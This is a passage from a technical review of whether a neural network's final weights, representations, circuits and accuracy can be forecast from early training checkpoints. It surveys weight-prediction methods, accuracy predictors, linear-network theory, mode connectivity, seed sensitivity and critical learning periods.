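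A whole layer can also lose most of its direct effect on the output. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that, in small transformers trained to match examples with labels, first-layer heads initially helped reduce the loss through a direct connection to the output. By the end of training, cutting that connection lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. The first layer could still pass information to the induction heads above it, so the change in its role doesn't mean it had become useless.

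Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, followed a more complex circuit in OLMo-2. They gave models a few sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for one topic and "bar" for another, followed by a new sentence to label. The full circuit finds earlier sentences of the same class and copies their label. Its parts appeared in the same order in the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models, although the smaller model never completed the sequence:

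| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a label that has already repeated | present at 21 billion tokens | present at 42 billion tokens |
| Usually withholding a label when none has repeated | between 315 and 839 billion | present at 42 billion tokens |
| Choosing a label by the class of the sentence | never, up to 4 trillion | by 630 billion tokens |

The smaller model is a natural example of the problem in Howe's second language. It had both of the earlier abilities for more than 3 trillion tokens but never developed the third. An alarm based on either earlier ability would have correctly predicted the third in the 7-billion-parameter model but would have been a false alarm in the smaller one.

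Gao and Gao also found evidence that some heads changed role during training in the larger, 7-billion-parameter model. They removed 16 duplicate-token heads and tested the model on prompts in which no label had repeated. Early in training, removing the heads made the model more likely to give a label, but in the trained model it made a label less likely. The size of this change is uncertain because they used only 30 prompts for each checkpoint, but a forecast based on the heads' early effect would have got the direction of their final effect wrong.

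## Predicting final weights and final accuracy from a partial run

A good forecast of the final weights would make most other structural forecasts unnecessary, because researchers could run inputs through the predicted weights and measure every representation, feature and circuit. Some researchers have built predictors of future weights, mainly to speed up training. Others predict just one number, the finished network's accuracy, and this is much easier.

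### Predicting each weight from its own history

In *Introspection*, Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017) noticed that most weights in small image classifiers hardly changed during training, and that the few that changed more mostly kept moving in the same direction. They trained a small neural network to predict a single weight's value at step 2t from its values at steps 0, 0.4t, 0.7t and t. The training data were about 800,000 weight histories from one network learning to recognise handwritten digits.

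To speed up a new network's training, the researchers paused it at step t, replaced every weight with its predicted final value and resumed ordinary training. The same predictor worked on other architectures and other images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training took 40,000 steps to reach 85.7% accuracy. Training with two or three of these replacements took about 28,000 steps, 30% fewer.

That saving doesn't mean the forecasts were accurate. In one schedule the last jump came at step 20,000, so it gave the network a forecast of its weights at step 40,000. An accurate forecast would have reached the target accuracy immediately, but the network needed about 8,000 more steps. (Earlier jumps had already changed its path, so this isn't a clean test.)

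Accuracy also tended to dip just after a jump. Sinha and colleagues attributed this to predicting each weight separately, which ignores how the weights work together. Suppose a neuron receives two inputs, both equal to 1, with weights of 10 and −9.9, so its output is 0.1. If the predicted weights are 10.2 and −9.7, each is only about 2% off, but the output is 0.5. Ordinary training corrected such errors within a few steps.

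The average error per weight is a poor guide to the error in the activations. It was 0.0034 on held-out weight histories, but a persistence forecast, which assumes each weight keeps its last observed value, would also have a small error when most weights barely move.

The method also has a limited range. A prediction made 10% of the way through a run extends only to 20%. Reaching the end would take more than three doublings, and each new prediction would build partly on the errors of the previous one.

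### Using the network's connections

Jang and colleagues introduced weight nowcaster networks in 2023. They use "nowcasting" to mean predicting the near future, whereas Howe used it for an alarm that sounds as the event happens. *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The predictor takes a weight's values from the last five epochs (passes over the training data), rescales them by their range, and predicts the change over the next five. The optimiser Adam trains the network for five epochs, the predicted change replaces the next five, and the cycle repeats. If every prediction were perfect, this schedule would skip half of the training.

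Like *Introspection*, this method predicts each weight from its own history alone. Knyazev and colleagues built a predictor, NiNo, that also uses the connections between weights. It represents the network as a graph with neurons as nodes and weights as links. A graph neural network passes information between connected neurons, so the forecast for one weight can depend on neighbouring weights. The input is again a short history of the weights. NiNo predicts their changes at several future points, so it can make short or long jumps.

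The graph has to reflect which neurons are interchangeable. In an ordinary layer, swapping two neurons along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, so a predictor should treat the two versions alike. In an attention layer, neurons can swap places within a head, but swapping them between heads can change the output because each head computes its own attention pattern. Earlier graphs of transformers did not represent this restriction, and Knyazev and colleagues added a separate node for each head to do so.

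NiNo reduced the number of steps needed to match Adam's performance by up to 50% on vision and language tasks. Like the savings from *Introspection*, this figure measures how quickly a network reaches a target when ordinary training follows each jump. Forecasting the finished network from an early checkpoint would require predicting much further ahead, with no training afterwards to correct the forecast.

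### Fitting a linear rule to a single run

Koopman methods can work without any earlier runs. They treat the next state of the weights as a fixed linear function of the current one,

$$\theta_{t+1}\approx A\,\theta_t+b,$$

estimate $A$ and $b$ from the checkpoints so far, and apply the rule as many times as needed. The name comes from the mathematician Bernard Koopman, who showed in 1931 that a nonlinear system can be described by a linear rule if one tracks functions of its state instead of the state itself. An exact description may need infinitely many functions, so practical methods settle for a limited set, which can be just the weights. A network also has far more weights than checkpoints, so it helps to reduce the trajectory to a few main directions first.

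For example, if a weight's values at three equally spaced checkpoints are 1.00, 1.50 and 1.75, they fit the rule $w_{t+1}=0.5\,w_t+1$ exactly. The rule predicts 1.875 at the next checkpoint and a final value of 2.

The rule has no built-in limit on how far ahead it can predict, but small errors grow. If noise had raised the third value by 0.05, to 1.80, the steps would seem to shrink by a factor of 0.6 instead of 0.5, and the predicted final value would rise by 0.25, to 2.25.

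The rule also has to stay the same for the rest of training, which is a strong assumption. Changing the learning rate changes how fast every weight moves. Even at a constant learning rate, a converging linear rule predicts that weight changes shrink by a fixed factor per step and soon become negligible. But the language-model losses described earlier kept falling by a roughly fixed percentage each time the number of steps doubled. If the weights slow down in a similar way, a linear rule fitted early would predict that they stop moving earlier than they do.

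### Checkpoint averaging

Some of the difference between an early checkpoint and the final one is noise from the random batches, which makes the weights jitter around a slower path. Developers usually reduce the learning rate toward the end of training, which shrinks the jitter. A persistence forecast therefore uses a noisy network to predict a much less noisy one.

Checkpoint averaging approximates the effect of learning-rate decay without further training. It replaces each weight with its mean over the last $n$ checkpoints. If the jitter in those checkpoints is independent, averaging divides its variance by $n$. Near the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss surface, the extra loss from jitter falls by the same factor. Measuring the effect of decay directly at an intermediate step requires copying the network and training the copy at a falling learning rate.

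However, the average lags behind the latest checkpoint. Ten checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart are on average 4,500 steps older than the latest one. If the weights are still moving steadily, the averaged weights will be close to the run's weights from 4,500 steps earlier.

Averaging approximates the network that a developer would get by decaying the learning rate now. It gives no information about what the network would learn in the rest of the run, and decay may change representations in ways that averaging doesn't reproduce. The averaged network is still a sensible starting point for a persistence forecast, particularly when the final checkpoint comes after a long decay.

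Smoothing could also explain some of the training steps that weight predictors save. A predictor can't forecast the random jitter at a future step, so its predicted weights are probably smoother than the weights training would produce. Comparing each jump with a plain average of the same checkpoints would separate the benefit of smoothing from the benefit of forecasting.

### From predicted weights to predicted representations

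To turn a weight forecast into a representation forecast, one loads the predicted weights into the network, runs a fixed set of test inputs through it and records each layer's activations. One then records the activations of the true final checkpoint on the same inputs and computes the CKA between the two sets. The baseline is the persistence forecast, which assumes that the network will stay as it is at the current checkpoint. As in the correction for untrained networks, the forecast is judged by the share of the baseline's remaining distance to 1 that it covers. If the current checkpoint scores 0.80 and the predicted network 0.85, the forecast has closed a quarter of the gap. If the predicted network scores below 0.80, the forecast is worse than assuming no change.

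Showing that a method saves training steps can't replace this test, because the network that reaches the target accuracy has trained further since the last jump and may not be the network that an uninterrupted run would have produced. In *Introspection*, accuracy dipped immediately after the jumps, so the predicted weights' representations may also have been further from the final ones than those of the weights they replaced.

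### Final accuracy after one epoch

Accuracy is easier to predict, at least when the runs differ a lot. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, trained 23,788 small image classifiers for up to 15 epochs each, across three architectures and two datasets. Their predictor used each run's loss and training accuracy, the consistency of its gradients, the growth of its weights, and four training settings, including the learning rate and batch size. It did not compare a run with others in progress.

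After one epoch, the predictions explained 84% to 97% of the variance in final accuracy on held-out configurations, depending on the architecture and dataset. After five epochs, they explained 92% to 99%. Most of the predictable variation was therefore visible a fifteenth of the way through the run.

These percentages are high partly because final accuracy varied so widely between runs. A third of the ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-10 finished below 45% accuracy. Predictions made after five epochs explained 96.4% of the variance with a root-mean-square error of 5.7 percentage points, which implies that final accuracies had a standard deviation of about 30 points. An error of 5.7 points is small enough to spot runs that will fail. But if a set of runs differed by only 1 point, that error would be much larger than the error from predicting the average for every run.

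Much of the information also came from the settings, which the experimenter knows before training starts. For the same group of networks, adding the settings to the loss and accuracy curves reduced the average error from about 7.5 points to 4.0. In a separate comparison without the settings, adding gradient and weight measurements to the curves consistently raised the share of variance explained, by 0.5 to 6 percentage points, though the improvement was often small.

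The held-out test was also somewhat easier than it sounds, because Naik and colleagues deliberately sampled many settings near the boundary between success and failure, so some held-out configurations were probably close to ones used for fitting. They never repeated a configuration with a different seed, so we can't tell from the study whether early measurements distinguish runs with identical settings.

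The worst errors came from runs that looked reasonable for five epochs and then stalled or collapsed. In the ResNet-18 group, the failure predictor missed 19 of 289 failures. The accompanying accuracy predictor forecast final accuracies of up to about 45% for some runs that ended near 10%, which is chance for ten classes.

Predictions also transferred unevenly to other kinds of run. A predictor fitted to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 worked well for another convolutional network on the same images. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the same predictor's average error for ResNet-18 was 31.3 points, compared with 3.8 for a predictor fitted to that dataset. Most of this error came from a difference in scale, since typical accuracy was over 20 points higher on Fashion-MNIST, but predicted and actual rankings also correlated at only 0.52.

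### What the weights add to the learning curve

Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026), in *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, tested whether the checkpoints themselves help to predict accuracy. They used nine "model zoos", each a collection of 147 to 2,560 image classifiers with saved checkpoints. They fitted each predictor to finished runs and then applied it to other runs from the same zoo, which Stecher and colleagues did not do with their forecast of lasting features.

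Current accuracy can be a misleading guide to final accuracy. In a zoo of ResNet-18 networks trained for 100 epochs, the agreement between the current and final accuracy rankings (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.814 at epoch 10 to 0.551 at epoch 50, then rose toward 1. Ignoring ties, about 91% of pairs were in their final order at epoch 10 but only 78% at epoch 50, so a persistence forecast of the ranking was more accurate at epoch 10 than halfway through the run.

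Städeli and colleagues described each checkpoint in two ways. One was a list of simple statistics, such as the mean and spread of the weights. The other came from SANE, an autoencoder that converts a network's weights into a sequence of short vectors. Their baseline was LCNet, a neural network that predicts the rest of a learning curve from the part already seen.

For final accuracy, the best SANE-based predictor reduced the root-mean-square error relative to LCNet by a median of 37.9% across the nine zoos, and the best predictor using weight statistics reduced it by a median of 32.1%. For accuracy five epochs ahead, weight statistics did better than SANE in six zoos. Städeli and colleagues chose the best configurations on the same validation runs they used to report these errors, so the reductions are probably somewhat overstated.

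They then tested the predictors by repeatedly stopping the runs with the lowest predicted accuracy. The table shows the results for the three zoos of ResNet-18 networks and vision transformers, where the outcomes varied most. The second column gives the average final accuracy lost by stopping a run that would have been better than every survivor. The third gives the share of the truly best runs among the survivors.

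| Basis for ranking the runs | Accuracy lost (points) | Best runs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Current accuracy | 6.4 | 11% |
| LCNet | 2.5 | 10% |
| Decision trees on accuracy and loss history | 0.5 | 20% |
| Decision trees on history and weight statistics | 0.2 | 72% |
| Decision trees on history and averaged SANE vectors | 1.9 | 44% |
| Transformer on history and the full SANE sequence | 9.9 | 19% |

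Most of the improvement over LCNet came from using the learning curve better, without using the weights. Adding weight statistics mainly helped keep more of the best runs. The SANE-based methods had the lowest errors in most zoos but were worse at choosing runs, and one did worse than selecting by current accuracy. The two results can differ because selection depends on the order of the few runs near the cut-off, while average error counts every run.

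Even the 72% may not come from anything the networks had learned. The ResNet-18 networks differed mainly in width, and statistics of the weights could reveal a network's width. In one of these zoos, the statistics identified the best runs almost perfectly. Städeli and colleagues point out that separating the effect of width from that of learning would require a predictor given the configuration directly. In the six zoos of convolutional networks, where the best runs were nearly equal, choosing runs by current accuracy lost only half a point, and no predictor improved on that by more than about 0.1 points.

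SANE's compressed vectors could also be used to forecast the weights themselves. Städeli and colleagues cite LFNT, a 2026 submission under review that forecasts training trajectories in a similar compressed space.

### Why an accuracy forecast need not be a structural one

One of the zoos contained 1,000 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seeds. Their final accuracies had a standard deviation of less than one point, so predicting the average for every network would usually have been right to within about a point, without using any checkpoints. But that prediction would have given no information about how the networks differed internally, and Mutlu's pairs of digit classifiers show that networks with equal accuracy can differ internally.

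Using the weights as inputs doesn't mean the forecast predicts structure either. A predictor can learn that fast-growing weights usually lead to failure without learning which features or circuits will form. Predicting failure might be enough for the failed runs, because a network that performs at chance probably lacks most useful structure. For successful runs, accuracy leaves much more of the structure undetermined.

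Researchers could use the same zoos to test forecasts of internal structure directly. They could keep the inputs and the split between runs but replace final accuracy with a structural measure, such as the final effective rank of a layer or its final CKA with a fixed reference network. For a fair comparison, the baseline would need to include each network's settings as well as its current value on that measure.

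### How noisy one checkpoint's score can be

A forecast of a final score also depends on how stable that score is. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained 12 pairs of language models, from three model sizes and four mixtures of training text. One model in each pair first spent 500 steps on sequences of artificial brackets. They compared the models every 1,000 steps up to step 10,000.

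On BLiMP, a test of whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, which model in a pair scored higher often depended on the checkpoint. In 6 of the 12 pairs, the model that was ahead at the last checkpoint was behind on average over the last six. In one pair, the model with bracket training was ahead by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint, but it was ahead at only two of the last six and behind by 0.28 points on average.

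An average over ten other benchmarks was much steadier. Its sign was always the same at the last checkpoint as in the six-checkpoint average, and the two estimates differed by 0.54 points on average, compared with 1.50 for BLiMP. Within BLiMP, the questions about meaning fluctuated most. The test sentences were the same every time, so the fluctuations came from changes in the models.

Some of these changes may be real effects of learning-rate decay, which took place over the last tenth of each run. In a longer comparison of 3-billion-parameter models, the BLiMP difference went from −0.7 points at 84 billion tokens to −15.5 at 100 billion, and the decay took place between those two checkpoints. The difference on the other benchmarks stayed positive. One final checkpoint isn't enough to tell whether such a drop is a lasting effect of the decay or a fluctuation.

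This noise limits how good any forecast can appear. If the true differences between runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise in each final checkpoint's score also has a standard deviation of 1 point, even a perfect forecast of the true differences will explain only half of the variance in final scores.

Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints reduces the problem, though neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so six of them provide less information than six independent measurements. This is different from averaging their weights, which creates a new network with its own score. Averaging scores also doesn't remove the variation between seeds, and Yamaguchi and colleagues had only one run for most configurations. Structural forecasts need the same precaution, because a similarity-to-final curve treats one checkpoint as the final structure. Recomputing the curve with each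 of several late checkpoints as the reference would show how much it depends on that choice.

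## Why early training can fix later structure

An early checkpoint may resemble the finished network because the data lead every run to the same structure, so a different start would have produced it too. But early training can also fix structure that might have turned out differently. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have used models simple enough to solve mathematically and experiments that change only part of a run.

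### A network with a known solution

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training dynamics of a linear network with one hidden layer. The network multiplies the input by one weight matrix and the result by another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but having two changes how the network learns, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the current size of the other's weights.

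The solution begins with the table of correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data. A singular value decomposition splits this table into modes, each of which links one pattern across the inputs to one pattern across the outputs. In data about living things, a strong mode might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish. If $s$ is a mode's strength in the data and $u$ is the strength with which the network currently represents it, then

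$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),\qquad u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0},$$

where $u_0$ is the starting strength and $\tau$ is a time constant equal to 1 divided by the learning rate. Growth is slow while $u$ is small, because each matrix passes little signal to the other, and it stops when $u$ reaches $s$. A mode reaches half of its final strength at

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\Big(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\Big),$$

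so the network learns strong modes first.

Suppose the data have two modes, with strengths 4 and 1. The network's learned strength for each mode starts at 0.001, and the time constant is 1. The stronger mode reaches half its full strength at time 1.04, and the weaker one at time 3.45.

| Time | Mode of strength 4 | Mode of strength 1 | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100% |
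| 1.04 | 2.0 | 0.008 | 29% |
| 1.7 | 3.98 | 0.029 | 6% |
| 3.45 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.99 | 0% |

At time 1.7, the network represents the first mode almost fully, but the second is at only 3% of its final strength. A persistence forecast would keep it at 3%. A straight line through its values at times 1.5 and 1.7 predicts 0.23 at time 6, and an exponential curve through the same points predicts more than 100. CKA would not reveal that the second mode is still weak. If the patterns average zero across the inputs, the hidden layer's CKA with its final form is already 0.97.

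Both modes can be predicted from the correlations in the data before training begins. Saxe and colleagues also showed that training has only one stable outcome for what the network computes. If the hidden layer has too few units for all the modes, the network ends up with the strongest ones. It is harder to predict when the network will learn each mode, because the timing depends on the starting strength. If the starting strength were ten times smaller, the network would learn the stronger mode 0.29 time units later and the weaker one 1.15 time units later.

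A forecaster would still need a checkpoint to find each mode's direction in the hidden layer. In the solved case, the starting weights give each mode its own direction, which never changes. Networks with different starting weights can therefore learn the same modes along unrelated directions, which would explain the nearly perpendicular subspaces in the BERT runs with different seeds.

The formula assumes that the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and equally variable), the learning rate is small, the two layers start out balanced, and the starting weights keep the modes from interfering with each other. Saxe and colleagues also simulated networks that started from small random weights, using data generated from a branching tree, with 32 items and 1,000 features. The learning curves followed the formula reasonably well, although competition between modes delayed them somewhat. A network with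 a tanh nonlinearity behaved similarly, but the researchers warned that this probably depended on the task.

### Silent alignment

In the example above, the loss fell as each mode grew. But under some conditions, a network's internal structure can take its final shape before the loss has fallen noticeably. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) call this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*.

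They track the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on input $x'$ would change the network's output for input $x$:

$$K(x,x')=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta}\cdot\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta},$$

where $f$ is the output and $\theta$ the weights. Like the tables that CKA compares, the kernel is a table of similarities between inputs, but it comes from gradients instead of activations.

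For a two-layer linear network with a single output, they found two phases. In the first, the kernel turns toward the input direction that matters for the task, which takes a time of about $1/s$ however small the starting weights are. The second begins at about $\frac1s\ln(s/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the scale of the starting weights. In this phase, the loss falls and the kernel changes only in overall size. With $s=1$ and $\sigma=0.01$, the second phase begins after about nine times as long as the kernel takes to turn.

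The same order appeared in a small nonlinear network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The kernel's alignment with the correct answers levelled off at about time 50, before the loss began to fall at about time 300.

Silent alignment would in principle let someone calculate the finished network's predictions from a checkpoint at which the loss was still high. Once the kernel changes only in size, a formula called kernel regression gives the final outputs from the kernel and the training labels, and the kernel's overall size cancels out. Atanasov and colleagues confirmed that the formula works well with the final kernel and poorly with the initial one. They did not report predictions from a kernel taken in between, which a forecaster would use.

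The effect requires whitened data. If some input directions vary more than others, the first layer initially turns toward a direction that favors high variance as well as relevance to the task, and has to turn again as the loss falls. For example, if the task depends equally on two input directions but one has ten times the variance of the other, the early direction is about 39° away from the final one. When Atanasov and colleagues trained networks on ordinary photographs without fully whitening them, the alignment kept changing while the loss fell.

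With several outputs, the slowest alignment must also finish well before the fastest learning begins. For a two-layer network, this requires

$$\frac{1}{s_{\min}}\ll\frac{1}{s_{\max}}\ln\frac{s_{\max}}{u_0}.$$

In the example with strengths 4 and 1, the left side is 1 and the right side is about 2.1, so the two are not clearly separated. Making the right side ten times the left would require a starting strength of about $2\times10^{-17}$. The effect is therefore fragile, even in a linear network, when the modes differ a lot in strength.

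### Neural collapse

For image classifiers, the number of classes alone can predict part of the final structure. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho studied classifiers trained well beyond the point where they made no more errors on the training images. In the last layer, the activations for images of the same class gathered around their average. After the researchers subtracted the overall mean, the class averages approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine between any two classes of

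$$-\frac{1}{C-1},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. Three classes end up 120° apart and ten classes about 96° apart, which is as far apart as equal angles allow. The weights that turn the last layer into class scores lined up with the same directions.

The pattern appeared in three architectures and seven datasets, so someone could have forecast these angles before training started. However, the rule doesn't predict the orientation of the whole arrangement in the activation space, which can be anything, and it doesn't cover the earlier layers. Because all classes end up equally far apart, the class averages no longer show that cats resemble dogs more than trucks.

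The rule requires balanced classes and training that continues after the training error reaches zero. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse does not occur on test images, and that in some settings more collapse on the training data is associated with worse test performance. Language models do not meet the conditions, because their tokens are not equally common and the preceding text rarely determines the next token completely. Their vocabularies are also too large for the exact arrangement.

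### Copies branched from one checkpoint

Neither the linear network's final modes nor the angles of neural collapse depend on what happens early in a particular run. To test whether anything else does, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, and trained each to the end with a different data order and different random alterations to the images. They then measured the error along the straight line between the two final sets of weights. If it rose by less than 2 percentage points, they counted the two networks as being in the same basin, a connected region of low loss.

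Copies that separated at the very start almost always ended in different basins, and the error between them rose to the level of random guessing. The only exception was a small network for handwritten digits. The other networks became stable partway through training:

| Network and data | Copies end in one basin if separated from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
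| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart. Frankle and colleagues checked whether this mattered for the two smaller networks by training the copies for a full-length run after every separation, and they got the same result. For the larger networks, the step at which they become stable depends on the measure. When stability is measured by error on the training images instead of the test images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any of the steps they tried.

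The experiment shows that early training fixes which basin the network ends up in. It doesn't show that someone could describe the final network from the checkpoint, because the researchers identified the basin by finishing both runs. Networks in the same basin can also differ in their representations and in their predictions on individual examples.

Frankle and colleagues trained a network to the end, removed its smallest weights, reset the rest to their values at an earlier step and trained them again. A reduced ResNet-50 reset to step 0 was 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the full network, but such reduced networks could reach full accuracy when reset to a suitable early step instead. A capable smaller network therefore exists early in training, but finding it this way requires the final weights.

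### Changing a single weight

Ordinary training adds new randomness at every step, so these branching experiments can't show whether one small early change is enough to alter the outcome. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies the same data in the same order and altered only one copy's weights, once. In a ResNet-20 at the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different basins. Half a percent of the way through training, the same changes had much less effect. Halfway through, only very large changes, about 10% of the size of the initial weights, affected which basin the altered copy reached.

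Kwok and colleagues tried matching the neurons of the two copies, in case only their order differed, but this didn't bring the copies closer. The copies' representations also differed, as measured by a version of CKA, and differed more when the alteration was earlier or larger. Early chance events can therefore affect the representation as well as the basin.

A longer learning-rate warmup, larger batches, or a wider and shallower network made training more stable, but even combining the two most effective measures did not remove the sensitivity at the start. Stability also doesn't always increase with training. When Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of BERT from different pretraining checkpoints on two language tasks, the copies that started from the last checkpoint diverged most.

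A language model can be highly sensitive to small weight changes well after pretraining begins. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 77-million-parameter model for 5,000 steps. At step 2,000, they changed a copy's weights by a relative size of $10^{-5}$ and continued training both versions on the same data. Within 200 steps, the two versions' top next-token predictions differed 35.7% of the time, although their losses were almost equal. On a test of 200 everyday-physics questions, 28 answers changed but accuracy stayed at 56.0%. The same change at step 4,000 altered none of the answers.

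Of the checkpoints Liu and colleagues selected, the most sensitive was at step 2,000 in one run, step 1,500 in a second and step 3,500 in a third. Later continuations from the first run still disagreed on about 27% of tokens after 1,000 steps. In many of these cases the model could have been almost undecided between the tokens, so the disagreements are not good evidence of a different representation. Liu and colleagues also did not test whether the continuations ended in different basins.

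Small changes to the optimiser's memory of past gradients had about as much effect as changes to the weights. Predicting how a run will continue is therefore harder from weights alone, because two checkpoints with identical weights can continue differently if their optimiser states differ. The effect was much weaker in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, where disagreement was 2.3% after 200 steps and about the same after 1,000.

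### Differences between seeds

A new seed changes far more than a single weight. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much the next-token probabilities of language models differed between seeds. At first, all models gave every token nearly the same probability. Their predictions then converged sharply and diverged sharply. The larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never recovered their earlier similarity.

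The first increase in similarity resembles the way the linear network learns its strongest modes, which come from the data and appear first under every seed. It also agrees with the PolyPythias result that models with different seeds gave many of the same answers around step 1,000. Predictions for common words and function words such as "the" became similar faster and more reliably than those for rare words and content words. A finished run with another seed should therefore be a better guide to how a model handles common words than rare ones, and more useful for large models than for small ones. However, these results concern the models' outputs, not their internal structure.

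*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses two-dimensional maps of internal structure to compare how four small models, trained from different seeds, developed. The large-scale layout was very similar in all four. One part of the map, called the spacing fin, appeared in every model but developed differently, with a group of tokens separating from the main body along the way in only two of them.

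The seed occasionally determines whether a run works at all. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) describes four language model training runs that had noise added to their data and differed only in their seeds. Two suffered a lasting rise in loss and two did not. With clean data, none of 20 seeds failed. The success of one of these noisy runs would therefore not have reliably predicted the success of another.

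### Critical periods

Poor data early in training can also do lasting damage. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and blurred every image for the first part of training. They then gave the network 160 passes over the clear images. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never reached normal accuracy, and its error rate was up to three times as high.

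They also blurred the images for 40 passes at different points in an otherwise normal run. Blurring did the most damage when it began around the 30th pass, during the period of fast learning. Later blurring did little or no harm. The effect also appeared with a constant learning rate, so the usual shrinking of updates during training can't be the whole explanation.

Only some kinds of early data caused the damage. Turning all the images upside down or shuffling the class labels had no lasting effect. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the objects. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learned from the blurred images to solve the task without fine detail, whereas it learned nothing about real images from the noise.

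Fisher information, which measures how much a small change to the weights changes the output, showed what had become fixed inside the network. In networks trained normally, the intermediate layers had the most influence on the output. In networks trained on blurred images, the top layer did. If the blur ended early, influence moved back to the intermediate layers. If it ended late, each layer's influence stayed about the same, so the early data had fixed how the work was divided between the layers as well as an ability.

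Critical periods come early in training, but we can't tell from this alone at which epoch a new network's period will end. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) criticises earlier work for offering no systematic way to find that epoch, and proposes a method for finding it during training.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, then found critical periods in a model that can be analysed mathematically. Their network added the outputs of two separate pathways, A and B, and they temporarily froze the weights in B. When they froze B for the first 150 epochs, A learned all the features. By epoch 750, both pathways had learned the features equally, and freezing B from then until epoch 900 did not change this. Freezing B at an intermediate point affected only the modes that the network had not yet learned.

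The growth formula explains why timing matters. In a two-layer version with balanced weights, both pathways grow at the same relative rate,

$$\frac1{u_A}\frac{du_A}{dt}=\frac1{u_B}\frac{du_B}{dt}=\frac2\tau\,(s-u_A-u_B),$$

so the ratio between them stays constant while both are learning. Take the mode of strength 4 again, with both pathways starting at 0.001 and a time constant of 1. If B pauses for the first 0.3 time units, A grows elevenfold. The ratio then stays at 11 to 1, and the network finishes with a strength of 3.67 in A and 0.33 in B. A pause after the network has learned the mode has no effect, because there is no remaining error to change the weights. In deeper networks, the stronger pathway also has a higher relative growth rate, which widens the gap. This fits Kleinman and colleagues' finding that early pauses matter more in deeper networks.

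The data determine the total strength of 4, but its division between the two pathways depends on what happened when both had less than 1% of that strength. Forecasting the division therefore requires an early checkpoint. The forecast would be right if it assumed that the ratio of the pathways' strengths will persist, but poor if it assumed that the strengths themselves will.

### When training forgets how it started

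The training method can also erase the effects of the starting weights, but these effects can persist under plain SGD at a low learning rate. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the size of the starting weights in a nine-layer image classifier. With this method, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, even though all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of their training images. Extending training to 5,000 epochs left the gap almost unchanged.

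With Adam, the gap shrank to 4.3 points. With a well-tuned version of SGD (higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered images), it disappeared. The linear network suggests one reason. Under very small, noise-free updates, the difference between the squared sizes of its two layers stays constant, so an initial imbalance persists. Weight decay shrinks this difference along with the weights.

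These results concern accuracy and the overall size of the starting weights, so they do not show that well-tuned training leads to the same internal structure every time. Kwok and colleagues trained ResNets with standard SGD settings, and a tiny change at the start still led to different basins. Training can remove the effect of the starting weights' overall size while their particular values still affect which solution the network finds.

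### Grammatical errors that set in early

Early mistakes can persist in language models too. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a model with Meta's OPT architecture on 100 million words for 30,800 steps. At each checkpoint, they tested it on the 67 kinds of grammatical contrast in BLiMP, each with 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each kind, they recorded whether the grammatical or the ungrammatical sentences were more predictable to the model on average, and compared the first 30% of checkpoints with the last 30%.

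| Average preference in early checkpoints | Correct in late checkpoints | Wrong in late checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 | 0 |
| Wrong | 9 | 24 |

A forecast that each early preference would persist would have been right for 58 of the 67 kinds, including every kind where the early preference was correct and 73% of those where it was wrong. Most of the lasting preferences seemed to form by about step 6,000, a fifth of the way through training. One of the 24 persistent errors had disappeared by the last five checkpoints, though.

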